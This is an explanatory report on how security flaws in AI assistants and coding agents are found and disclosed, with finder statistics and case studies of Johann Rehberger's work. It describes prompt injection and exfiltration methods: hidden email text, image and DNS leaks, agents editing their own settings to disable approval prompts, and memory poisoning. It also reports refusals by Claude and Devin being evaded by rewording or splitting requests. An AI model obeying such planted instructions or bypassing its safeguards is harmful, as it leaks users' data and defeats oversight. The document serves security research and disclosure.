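# Who finds the security flaws in AI products: independent researchers, small firms and what their work shows about assurance

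## How flaws in AI products are found, reported and made public

An AI product is a language model together with the software around it, such as an assistant that handles email, a coding agent that edits files or a chatbot that searches a company's documents. Like other software, these products have security flaws, which may let an attacker read private data or act in a user's name. The vendor, meaning the company that makes or runs the product, employs people to look for flaws. Outsiders, or independent researchers, look for them too. An outsider is anyone who does not work for the affected vendor, whatever their job, so the term covers security firms, university teams and individual bloggers. One claim is that outsiders found most of the serious flaws made public from 2023 to 2025, often by testing the live product by hand.

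Who finds the flaws in AI products matters to buyers. A bank choosing an AI assistant can rarely read its code, so it relies on the vendor's account of its own testing and on the public record of flaws. If outsiders found most of the flaws in that record, vendors released products with flaws that their own tests had missed or that they had not thought worth fixing. A product with no published flaws may then be one that no capable outsider has tested. If vendors find most flaws themselves and fix them quietly, the lack of published flaws is more reassuring. Assurance, meaning justified confidence that a product resists attack and the evidence for that confidence, depends partly on which of these is closer to the truth.

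### Prompt injection and its indirect form

Many of the published flaws start from a weakness in language models themselves. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the task and write something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead. Warning the model in advance about such instructions did not help. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the technique after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In both attacks a program joins its own commands and a stranger's text into one string, and whatever processes the string has no reliable way to separate the two. Database programmers have a good remedy, which is to pass the data separately from the command,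 and Willison hoped for something similar in language models. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' current architecture.

Goodside typed the hostile text straight into the model, and a user who does that is mostly attacking their own session. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that someone other than the user can attack an assistant by planting instructions in web pages or emails that it reads. They called this indirect prompt injection. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), defines the difference by splitting the model's input into three parts, ⟨s, u, d⟩: the developer's standing instructions *s*, the user's message *u*, and the data *d* that the product fetches, such as documents, emails and web pages. A direct injection puts the attacker's text in *u*,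 while an indirect one puts it in *d*, which the model should treat purely as material to work on.

Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on mock assistants and on a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. The mock assistants ran on OpenAI's models and had a simulated mailbox, address book, web search and memory. To attack Bing Chat, the researchers opened web pages containing hidden instructions beside its browser sidebar. The hidden text led the assistant to draw out a user's name in conversation and then offer a link with the name in its address. In the mock email client, the assistant forwarded the hostile message to people in the address book, much like a computer worm. Instructions hidden in a software package's comments could also steer GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, though far less reliably when the package was part of a larger program.

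The team demonstrated the attacks but reported no success rates. They planted nothing on the public web and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins. They noted that their attack prompts often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. The researchers came from Saarland University, the CISPA research centre and a company called sequire technology, so they were outsiders to OpenAI and Microsoft, the two vendors they notified. They called it a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, because it was already well known that prompts could steer a model.

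Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot solve it in practice. They list the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot among the exploits vendors have confirmed, and cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

### How an email can leak a file

In this invented case, an accountant uses an assistant that can read the accountant's mailbox and files. A stranger sends an email that looks like a routine supplier notice but has more text below in white on a white background. When the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant fetches the messages, and the model treats the hidden text as an instruction to look up the price the company plans to offer to buy a competitor and to include an image whose web address contains that price. The assistant searches the files with the accountant's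 permissions, finds the price and writes the summary with the image. The accountant's browser automatically requests the image, which sends the address, including the price, to the stranger's server. The accountant hasn't clicked on anything and sees an accurate summary with, at worst, a broken image.

Security researchers call such a sequence an exploit chain, meaning several weaknesses that together cause harm none of them causes alone. The accountant wants the assistant to read mail, search files and show pictures. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that a product must meet at once for this kind of theft to work: it has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, although an injected instruction may still do other damage, such as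 making the assistant send a colleague a fraudulent link.

Besides images, Microsoft (2025) lists other exfiltration channels, or ways to get data out of a product: links that the user has to click, tools that can write to a public place such as a code repository, and covert signals, where the attacker learns a single bit from whether the assistant used a tool. Willison listed seventeen products and features in which this pattern had appeared between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and xAI's Grok. He wrote that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exfiltration channel.

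Blocking images from unknown addresses is a more reliable repair than filtering out hostile instructions, because the block gives the same result every time, while a filter works on probabilities and will sometimes miss an instruction. Microsoft chose to block such images after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a leak through them, and it then blocked some related routes, including certain untrusted links. The model still follows injected instructions, however, so any channel left unguarded is another flaw.

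### What an endpoint scanner tests

An endpoint scanner sends many test prompts to one model interface and grades the replies. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is a free one with more than 190 probes. Each probe sends prompts meant to trigger one kind of failure, such as leaked training data, a jailbreak (talking a model into content it was trained to refuse) or an injected instruction. A detector then checks each response for that failure. By default, garak collects five responses to every prompt and reports a failure rate for each probe.

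Suppose a tester runs such a scanner on the model inside the accountant's assistant. The scanner can paste an email with hidden instructions into a prompt and check whether the reply follows them. It cannot observe the file search, because the model on its own has no files to search, or the leak, because the model returns only a line of text containing a web address. Whether that text triggers a request to a stranger's server depends on the code that displays the answer, the list of addresses the product permits and the browser. A model test can therefore mislead in both directions. A model may fail even though the product around it would prevent the leak by blocking outside images. It may also pass, yet be used in a product that blocks nothing and later receives an email with wording the scanner never tried.

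Some experimental evidence supports the general point. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the open model GPT-OSS-20B and 38 harmful requests that it refused when asked plainly. They reworded the requests automatically over several rounds, and the model complied with 15 of them. They then inserted those 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the work of a six-agent sales assistant built on the same model, where the success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the point. Some requests that had failed against the model alone succeeded once the attack took account of the assistant's conversation and tools. The study used one small model at its low reasoning level, had another model judge the results, and tried to elicit harmful text rather than steal data. It shows that the system around a model changes the result, but not how often a scanner would miss a leak like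 the accountant's.

NVIDIA also lets testers connect garak to a complete application with its tools and guardrails, so a test can reach the accountant's files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can give a polite answer while a tool call sends the data out, and a grader that reads only the answer will pass it. The tester therefore needs a success check, an observable result that proves the attack worked. In the accountant's case, the tester could put a made-up secret in a test file and set up a server that records whether the secret arrives.

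### From private report to public record

A researcher who has found the accountant's flaw, using test accounts, would normally tell the vendor first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economic study of the market for software flaws, describes the usual route, known as coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor directly, through a bug bounty programme, or through a coordinator such as the Zero Day Initiative. The vendor commonly gets a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before the details become public.

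The vendor's security staff then triage the report. They try to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it is a vulnerability and judge how serious it is. For AI products, deciding whether a flaw is a vulnerability can be difficult. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. A researcher who shows only that the model followed hidden text may have the report rejected, but would have a much stronger case if the attack sent the contents of a private file to the researcher's server.

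The industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the technical severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Under the current versions of CVSS, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. The score describes only the flaw itself, so a buyer cannot use it to learn how many customers were exposed or for how long.

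If the vendor accepts the report, it works on a fix and may pay a bounty, a reward for each valid report. Vendors differ a good deal in what they pay for and how they treat the people who report flaws. The flaw may also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label that scanners and security teams in different organisations can use to refer to the same flaw. Authorised issuers assign these identifiers, and large vendors such as Microsoft, Google and Apple are issuers for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the right of first refusal to the issuer with the most appropriate scope, which is often the vendor itself. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another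 issuer assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure.

The last stage is publication. The vendor issues a security advisory, which describes the flaw, the versions it affects and how to fix it. The CVE record usually appears at about the same time. Researchers often publish their own write-ups too, which can be very important for learning how the flaw was found. The issuer of a CVE record must name at least one affected product, but Mosk found that the official record names a finder for fewer than half of the 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026.

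### Fixes that leave no trace

All this suits software that customers install, because they have to learn about a flaw to update. Most AI assistants run on the vendor's servers, so when the vendor fixes a flaw there, every user gets the fix at once without having to do anything.

A 2019 provision allowed CVE issuers to assign a CVE to a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it, according to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022). In Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Lisa Olson of the company's security response centre acknowledged that cloud providers had not disclosed flaws they had found and fixed unless customers needed to act. She announced that Microsoft would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to do. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities*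 describes three flaws with 2025 identifiers that outsiders would probably never have heard of under the older practice. Microsoft had found all three in its cloud products through its own testing and fixed them without any action by users.

Microsoft's promise covers only critical flaws and binds only Microsoft. The CVE Program now forbids issuers of CVE numbers to reject a flaw solely because it is in a cloud service or an AI system. It recommends, but does not require, that they disclose a flaw and assign it a number if it could cause significant harm. A vendor that rates a leak as moderate, fixes it on the server and publishes nothing may therefore be within the rules. The only public record is then the researcher's blog post, if there is one.

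Open-source maintainers also sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Some maintainers had released the fix without publishing an advisory.

These gaps make the claim about outsiders hard to test, and they probably tilt the evidence in its favour. Independent researchers gain credit and sometimes customers by publishing what they find. A vendor that fixes a flaw on its own server has less to gain from publishing and some embarrassment to avoid. Outside reports can also go unpublished if the vendor fixes the flaw and the finder never writes it up, but when a vendor finds the flaw itself, there is no outside finder who might publish it. Mosk acknowledges the same limit in his data, which cover only disclosed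 flaws and so don't show how many were discovered or how many remain in the software.

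## Who is credited with finding flaws

Outsiders are credited with finding most disclosed flaws in software in general, so they may well find most of those in AI products too. Mosk sorted the 176,384 CVEs in his study by finder. Individual researchers found 52.6% of them, other organisations, such as security firms and universities, found 16.5%, and the affected vendors' own teams found 4.0%. The remaining 27.0% have no known finder. In 2024, about 7,200 outside people and teams were credited with at least one flaw.

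A high share of flaws found by outsiders is therefore weak evidence about AI vendors in particular. It would be stronger evidence if these vendors found a smaller share of the flaws in their own products than other large software companies do.

### Finders across all software

Mosk filled many gaps in the official record using vendors' advisories, bug bounty programmes, open-source databases and the code changes that fixed the flaws. This raised the share of CVEs with a known finder from 43.4% to 73.0%. He counted a CVE as an internal find if any finder worked for the affected vendor or the vendor said its own staff had found the flaw. He assigned other CVEs to an outside organisation if a credit named a team, an employer, an AI system or an automated tool, and to individuals only if the finders were listed without an employer. If a person used an AI model as a tool, he credited the person.

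These categories do not separate small finders from large ones. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, counts as another organisation when it finds a flaw in an Apple product. Someone credited as an individual may work for a security firm that is not named in the credit.

Much of the individuals' share comes from flaws in small web software. Before April 2026, three issuers that specialise in WordPress plugins and small web applications published about a third of all CVEs outside a group of thirteen large US firms. Many plugins come from one or two developers with no security team, so outsiders are almost bound to find most of the flaws in them. The thirteen large firms, which include Microsoft, Google, Apple, NVIDIA and Anthropic, are a better comparison for the makers of the best-known AI products.

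| Finder | All software, January 2024 to October 2026 | Thirteen large US firms, January 2024 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researcher | 52.6% | 34.4% |
| Another organisation or project | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| Vendor's own team | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Unknown | 27.0% | 25.1% |

Outsiders found 61.6% of the flaws at these firms, more than four times the share that the firms' own teams found. The figures stop at March 2026 because Anthropic then gave the firms early access, through Project Glasswing, to a much stronger tool for finding flaws, and their own teams began to find many more.

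### Why vendors' own finds are undercounted

In the main figures, Mosk counts a flaw as an internal find only on explicit evidence, which is often missing. A vendor has good reason to thank an outsider, who may otherwise stop reporting flaws to it, but little reason to name an employee. Vendors also differ in how often they name finders. Google's release notes for the Chrome browser name a finder for all 3,324 flaws that Mosk collected from them, while Oracle's patch notices do so for 9.3% of 6,387. Oracle may have found most of these flaws itself, or it may have thanked researchers for a whole batch of patches without matching names to flaws.

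To see how much this matters, Mosk recalculated the shares with two more groups counted as internal. The first is 7,186 CVEs that a vendor's own advisory lists without crediting anyone. The second is 11,742 fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with no reporter named in the code change. By the kernel developers' conventions, a missing name means that the developer who wrote the fix or a reviewer found the flaw. Including both groups raises the vendors' share from 4.0% to 14.7% for all software and from 13.3% to 24.7% for the large US firms.

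Even if the large firms' own teams had found every CVE whose finder is unknown, outsiders would still have found 61.6% and those teams 38.4%.

That calculation still leaves out the flaws that vendors fix quietly on their own servers. A flaw that a vendor catches before release also normally gets no CVE, since no customer ever ran the faulty version. Suppose a vendor's testers find 90 flaws in a new assistant before launch. After launch, outsiders find eight more, the vendor finds two more, and all ten become public. Outsiders would get 80% of the credit in the public record, although the vendor found 92 of the 100 flaws. A buyer could use the 80% figure to judge who tends to find the flaws that survive the vendor's testing, but not how thorough that testing was.

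### What the CVE counts say about AI

Several studies have counted AI-related CVEs, but they sort them by type of flaw or component rather than by who found them. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were conventional software flaws in the AI supply chain, meaning the libraries and tools developers use to build AI systems. The other third, about 0.52% of all the CVEs, involved attacks aimed at AI itself. Vendors and researchers have disclosed more of these since 2024.

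The security company Trend Micro reports a larger count. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues identified 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 in 2025 alone. For the five years that Maugeri studied, their yearly figures total 5,513, or 3.3% of all CVEs, about twice his share. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as AI. More than half of the Trend Micro total concerns graphics processors and other AI hardware, including drivers, and only 363 of the CVEs concern AI agents. A buyer can learn little from either total about how often assistants leak private data.

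The yearly figures include one clear case of a vendor looking for its own flaws and publishing them. The number of AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's security audits of TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning library. A similar audit of a chatbot that ran only on Google's own servers might not have added any CVEs.

Many AI flaws never get a CVE, whoever finds them. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that failures of a model itself, such as obeying an adversarial prompt, resemble vulnerabilities but do not meet the CVE definition. Developers also discuss security problems publicly without requesting an identifier. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers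 share code and models. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE identifier. Several discussions can concern the same flaw, but the gap between discussions and identifiers is very large.

No public dataset seems to sort flaws in AI products by type of finder. The closest is probably the list of disclosures from 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* that each record names the researcher and the affected model, but the format has no field for the kind of finder. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classified six real attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the hidden instruction and whether the attack changes the assistant's memory. None of the nine concerns the finder, although several of the researchers work at Microsoft's security response centre.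 Someone could match Mosk's finder data to the AI-related CVEs, but most flaws in hosted assistants would still be missing.

### A count of thirteen incidents

To study how attackers word their instructions, Damianakis and Psounis collected thirteen named prompt injection incidents disclosed between August 2024 and April 2026 and cited the original report of each. They did not total the finders, so the table below adds that count, sorting each incident by where its finder published. "Company" means the website or blog of a firm other than the affected vendor, and "individual" means a researcher's own site.

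| Disclosed | Affected product | Finder | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Slack AI | PromptArmor | Company |
| October 2024 | Claude's computer-use feature | HiddenLayer | Company |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Company |
| August 2025 | Perplexity's Comet browser | Brave | Company |
| August 2025 | GitHub Copilot | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| October 2025 | GitHub Copilot Chat | Legit Security | Company |
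| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas browser | NeuralTrust | Company |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas browser | Cyberhaven Labs | Company |
| October 2025 and January 2026 | Claude and Claude Cowork | Johann Rehberger, then PromptArmor | Both |
| February 2026 | OpenClaw agent | HiddenLayer | Company |
| February 2026 | GitHub Copilot in Codespaces | Orca Security | Company |
| March 2026 | Claude's web app | Oasis Security | Company |
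| April 2026 | Coding agents from GitHub, Anthropic and Google | Aonan Guan and two co-authors | Individual |

The affected vendors published none of the thirteen incidents. Other companies published ten, individuals published two, and one involved both. Nine of the incidents became public by the end of 2025, within the period of the original claim, and outsiders found all nine.

The list supports the claim about outsiders better than the claim about lone bloggers. Rehberger and Guan published on their own sites, but most of the other finders are companies that sell security products. Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Comet, is an exception. The list gives no staff numbers, so it cannot show how many of the finders were small firms.

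Thirteen incidents are also too few to show that AI vendors do worse than other large software companies. At the thirteen large US firms in Mosk's study, in-house teams found about 18% of the flaws with a known finder. If the same were true of AI products, a random sample of thirteen flaws would include none found in-house about 8% of the time. With Mosk's higher estimate of the in-house share, the chance falls to about 1%, which would be fairly strong evidence of a difference.

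Damianakis and Psounis chose thirteen incidents that already had names and public reports, so the set is far from a random sample. They acknowledge that it is small and leans towards products connected to tools. Vendors also have little reason to publicise the flaws they find themselves, so they could have found half of all such flaws and the list might look the same.

### Large companies among the outsiders

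Some outside finders are large companies. Tenable, which sells software for managing security flaws, is one of the 26 large firms in Mosk's comparison group. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT that the company had already reported to OpenAI.

Tenable's researchers combined several weaknesses to get around a sensible protection in ChatGPT. When ChatGPT opened a web page, a separate, less capable model read it without access to the user's saved memories. A malicious page could therefore mislead that model without reaching the user's private data. But the researchers found that the model's answer became part of the conversation, where ChatGPT could follow instructions planted in the answer.

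Three of the seven findings were ways to get hostile instructions into ChatGPT, through a page the user asked it to summarise, a page it found in a web search or a link the user clicked. The other four were ways to pass instructions from one model to another, hide them from the user, get past a check on outgoing links and store an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The researchers combined these findings into four complete demonstrations. In one, run on the older GPT-4o model, the stored instruction made ChatGPT leak private information every time the user sent a message, even in new conversations.

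Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o and worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. Several could still be exploited in GPT-5 when Tenable published its findings.

Tenable's researchers studied ChatGPT's standing instructions, built their own websites with harmless content, and experimented on the live product to learn what information each part could access. They did not need OpenAI's code, and a patient individual could have used the same methods, though Tenable's size may have given its staff time for the work and some influence with OpenAI.

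Five weeks earlier the company had published similar findings about Google's AI assistant, Gemini. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws that Google had fixed in different parts of Gemini. One let an attacker inject instructions through the feature that personalises search results, and another let an attacker do so through log entries that Gemini's cloud assistant read. The third let an attacker use Gemini's browsing tool to extract the user's saved information and location.

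Independent researchers can also report flaws through large firms. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, for example, pays researchers for flaws and passes them on to vendors. Girnus and colleagues count 35 AI-related cases from the programme, including 15 that affected NVIDIA and eight that affected the Chinese company Tencent. Eight of the 35 (23%) received a critical severity score, compared with 11% of all scored AI-related CVEs. The programme may attract more serious flaws because it pays for them, so the difference does not show that outsiders generally find more serious flaws than vendors do.

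### Vendors' accounts of their own testing

Vendors do test their AI products, and some have described how. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, draws on tests of more than 100 products by the company's AI red team, a group of employees who attack its products as an outsider would. Two of its lessons are that attackers do not need advanced mathematics to break an AI system, and that automated tools help to cover more risks but cannot replace human judgement. In one case study, a video-processing application contained an outdated component that let an attacker make the server send requests of the attacker's choosing. This is an old weakness in conventional software, and testing the model alone would not have found it.

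In-house teams therefore also test whole products by hand. Microsoft's paper presents lessons and selected cases, but not a full list of flaws with dates, severity scores and finders. Readers cannot tell from it how many serious flaws the team stopped before release, or compare that number with the flaws that outsiders later found in Microsoft's products.

Google has relied more on automation in the testing it describes publicly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains how the company continuously runs a set of automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacks are adaptive, changing their wording in response to the model and its defences. The tests place hostile instructions in data that Gemini reads while using tools, and measure how often it follows them. Google used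 the results to train later versions to resist such instructions.

This work can make Gemini safer without producing any disclosed flaws, because its results are attack success rates for whole versions of a model. A lower rate protects users, but it gives Google no single defect to put in an advisory and no finder to credit. Google's team measured how well the model resisted hostile text, while Tenable's researchers, whose findings came four months later, looked for places where such text could enter the finished product, including log entries that a cloud customer might never think of as a message to an AI.

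## Johann Rehberger's tests of many AI products, 2023 to 2026

Johann Rehberger appears twice in that list of incidents, which includes only a small part of his work. Since 2023 he has reported flaws to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and several start-ups, and has described many of them on his blog, Embrace The Red. He mostly tests live products by hand and reuses a small set of techniques across them. His record is probably the best evidence that a single outsider can find serious flaws that vendors have left in their products.

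Rehberger has more than twenty years of experience in security testing, according to CCC's *Speaker Profile*, published for a German hacker conference in December 2025. He set up a red team in Microsoft's Azure Data division, built another at Uber and now directs the red team at Electronic Arts, a video game company. Electronic Arts makes none of the AI products he has written about, so he is an outsider to all of their vendors, including Microsoft.

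It is less clear who pays for the research. The conference profile lists it as something he does alongside his jobs and mentions no sponsor. *Johann Rehberger*, an entry in the business directory The Org, lists him as the owner of WUNDERWUZZI, LLC since 2014 but does not show whether the company earns anything from this work. He has reported flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, and he bought at least one expensive subscription himself. Most likely, he lives on his salary and pays for the testing himself, perhaps with some help from bounties.

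### How Rehberger looks for flaws

In Strike Graph's *Hijacking AI Memory* (2025), a podcast interview, Rehberger said he knew little about machine learning until he spent three or four months studying it. He then built a small website for detecting huskies in photographs and drew a diagram of how data moved through it. The diagram led him to a basic weakness in the standard software for loading a model, which did not check whether anyone had tampered with the file. He concluded that machine learning researchers and traditional security testers were both neglecting the places where developers connect models to other software.

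Rehberger usually starts testing a new AI product by getting the model to print its standing instructions, because these often list the tools it can use. He then checks which tools could do the most harm, whether a stranger's text can trigger them, and whether the product asks the user before running them.

Rehberger had expected OpenAI to give ChatGPT a long-term memory, and he tested the feature when it arrived. ChatGPT's standing instructions listed a tool for saving memories, which he could trigger from an uploaded document or image and later from a web page. In a harmless test, he planted a false memory that the user was 102 years old, and ChatGPT recalled it in a new conversation. He then stored an instruction that made ChatGPT send every later message to an outside server. He called this SpAIware, and Tenable's 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT used much the same idea.

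### From rendered images to the Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger's first ChatGPT findings, in 2023, included leaks through images, the channel in the accountant example. In June 2024 he reported the same leak in GitHub Copilot Chat. By then, Willison could list earlier cases in ChatGPT, Google's Bard and NotebookLM, Amazon Q and Writer.com. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from showing images from untrusted sites. Rehberger found the leak again that August in Google AI Studio and that December in Claude's iPhone app, where Anthropic fixed it.

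He reused other techniques too. In February 2025 he tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. Operator usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but some web pages send text to a server while the user is still typing. Rehberger used such a page to obtain a private email address from an account the user had logged into. OpenAI added a protection, and the same trick later worked when he tried it on another company's agent.

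In August 2025 Rehberger published a report almost every day in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, of which 27 concern fifteen named products. Windsurf has four posts. Devin, Amp, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer have three each, and OpenHands has two. ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Manus, AWS Kiro, Cline and a file-access tool from Anthropic have one each. Most of the products are coding agents, which can read a programmer's files and run commands.

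The table groups some of the findings by mechanism. It draws on that list, Willison's summaries in *The Summer of Johann* (2025), and Rehberger's talk slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025).

| Mechanism | How it works | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The product loads an image from an address that contains private data | ChatGPT, Cursor, Amp, Devin, Jules |
| DNS lookups | The product looks up an internet name that contains private data | Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer |
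| Invisible characters | The attacker writes instructions in characters that the model reads but the screen does not show | Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf |
| Changed settings | The agent edits its own configuration and so removes a restriction | GitHub Copilot, Amp, AWS Kiro |
| Exposed ports | The agent opens the machine it works on to connections from the internet | Devin, Manus |

Invisible characters only hide the attack from the user, so the attacker still needs some other weakness to steal data or run a program.

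Rehberger calls the usual sequence the AI Kill Chain. It begins with prompt injection. The agent then becomes a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who should not have them. Finally, it uses a tool without asking the user. Requiring a person to approve each risky action should break the chain, but several of the August findings were ways around the approval step.

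The last post described AgentHopper, an experimental virus that Rehberger built to show how these flaws could combine. A single set of hidden instructions contained a different attack for each of several coding agents. If one of these agents read an infected project, the virus could copy itself into the developer's other projects and reach colleagues who downloaded them. Rehberger limited the experiment to his own demonstration projects and had to approve each step of the virus's spread. He wrote much of the virus with Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI.

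### Running an attacker's program through GitHub Copilot

VS Code is Microsoft's free code editor, and GitHub Copilot can work inside it as an agent. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger explains how a stranger's text could make Copilot run a program on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of flaw.

Rehberger first noticed that Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without the developer's approval, and that it saved the changes to disk immediately. He then looked for VS Code features that depended on files in that folder. He found an experimental setting, present in the ordinary version of the editor, that turned off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation.

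The complete attack had four steps:

1. The attacker plants instructions in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report.
2. The developer asks Copilot to work with that material. The model follows the instructions and adds the setting to the project's configuration file.
3. The setting takes effect at once, and Copilot stops asking for permission.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command, which can differ according to the computer's operating system.

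Rehberger's basic demonstration opened the calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an attack can run any program. In another demonstration, the computer connected to a server from which he could control it. He also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was unreliable, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about them.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix on 12 August. Two other outsiders, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk, had also found the flaw. Microsoft may have learned of it from one of them or from its own staff, which weakens the case as evidence that the company had missed the flaw.

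The official record for CVE-2025-53773, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw 7.8 (high) and does not name who found it. It lists only Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft editor, as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code. A company that relied on that list to check its computers would not have known to update VS Code.

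Rehberger noticed that Copilot could change other files to similar effect, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run. In November, Marzuk reported a way around the August fix in a post included in *CVE-2025-53773*, Intruder's page of public posts about the flaw. Microsoft fixed the bypass under a new identifier, CVE-2025-64660.

In September Rehberger described a variation that applies when two agents share a project on the same computer. Even if neither agent can change its own settings, each may be able to change the other's. Neither vendor would find this flaw by testing its agent alone.

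### Data leaving Claude Code through DNS

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission before running most commands. Rehberger describes a flaw in how it handled the commands it could run without asking in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*.

While using the product normally, Rehberger noticed that it ran a few commands without asking, including one that displays the current user's name. He searched the program's code for that command and found a list of commands that Anthropic had approved in advance. He then gave Claude the list and asked whether any of the commands could get around the protection. Claude identified four network commands that could send data out.

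All four could send queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A query can travel to a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker who owns example.com can therefore collect a password, without any web page loading, by making someone else's computer look up "password.example.com" and recording the query.

Rehberger put hidden instructions in a source file and asked Claude Code to examine it. The agent read an API key, a kind of password for programs, from another file in the project, made it part of an address on a domain that Rehberger controlled, and looked up that address. The lookup sent the key to his server, and Claude Code never asked for approval.

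Claude refused Rehberger's first, more direct requests, so he reworded them to make their purpose less obvious. It also tended to refuse to contact the domains of well-known security testing services, but it accepted his own ordinary domain. An automated test using one of the well-known domains could therefore have reported that Claude Code was safe when a real attacker would have succeeded.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four commands from the approved list. Anthropic rated it 7.1, also high, and told him on 6 June that it had released a fix, which most users received automatically. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) shows that the issuer reserved the identifier, CVE-2025-55284, on 12 August, the day after Rehberger's post, and published the record on 16 August, ten weeks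 after the fix. The record lists the source of the discovery as "UNKNOWN". Someone counting finders from CVE records alone would not credit Rehberger with this flaw or the one in Copilot.

The same attack worked on Amazon Q Developer. Researchers at another company later found a related gap in a different Claude product, as Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* explains. That product blocked ordinary web traffic from the environment where Claude ran code but did not apply the same restrictions to DNS lookups.

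### What a test of Devin cost

Rehberger paid $500 for 30 days' access to Devin, a coding agent made by the start-up Cognition. He notes in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* that Cognition has since introduced a cheaper plan. The $500 doesn't include his time or the server he already had, which he used to control a compromised machine.

The subscription led to three posts, which show that a web page or bug report could make Devin run an attacker's software, reveal stored passwords or expose private files on the internet. Devin initially refused some requests, but Rehberger got past the refusals by splitting the task into less suspicious parts. He found several ways to get data out, including the familiar one through images. In Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, he also reports that one protection worked, as Cognition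 had apparently turned off automatic link previews in Slack, which can leak data much as images can.

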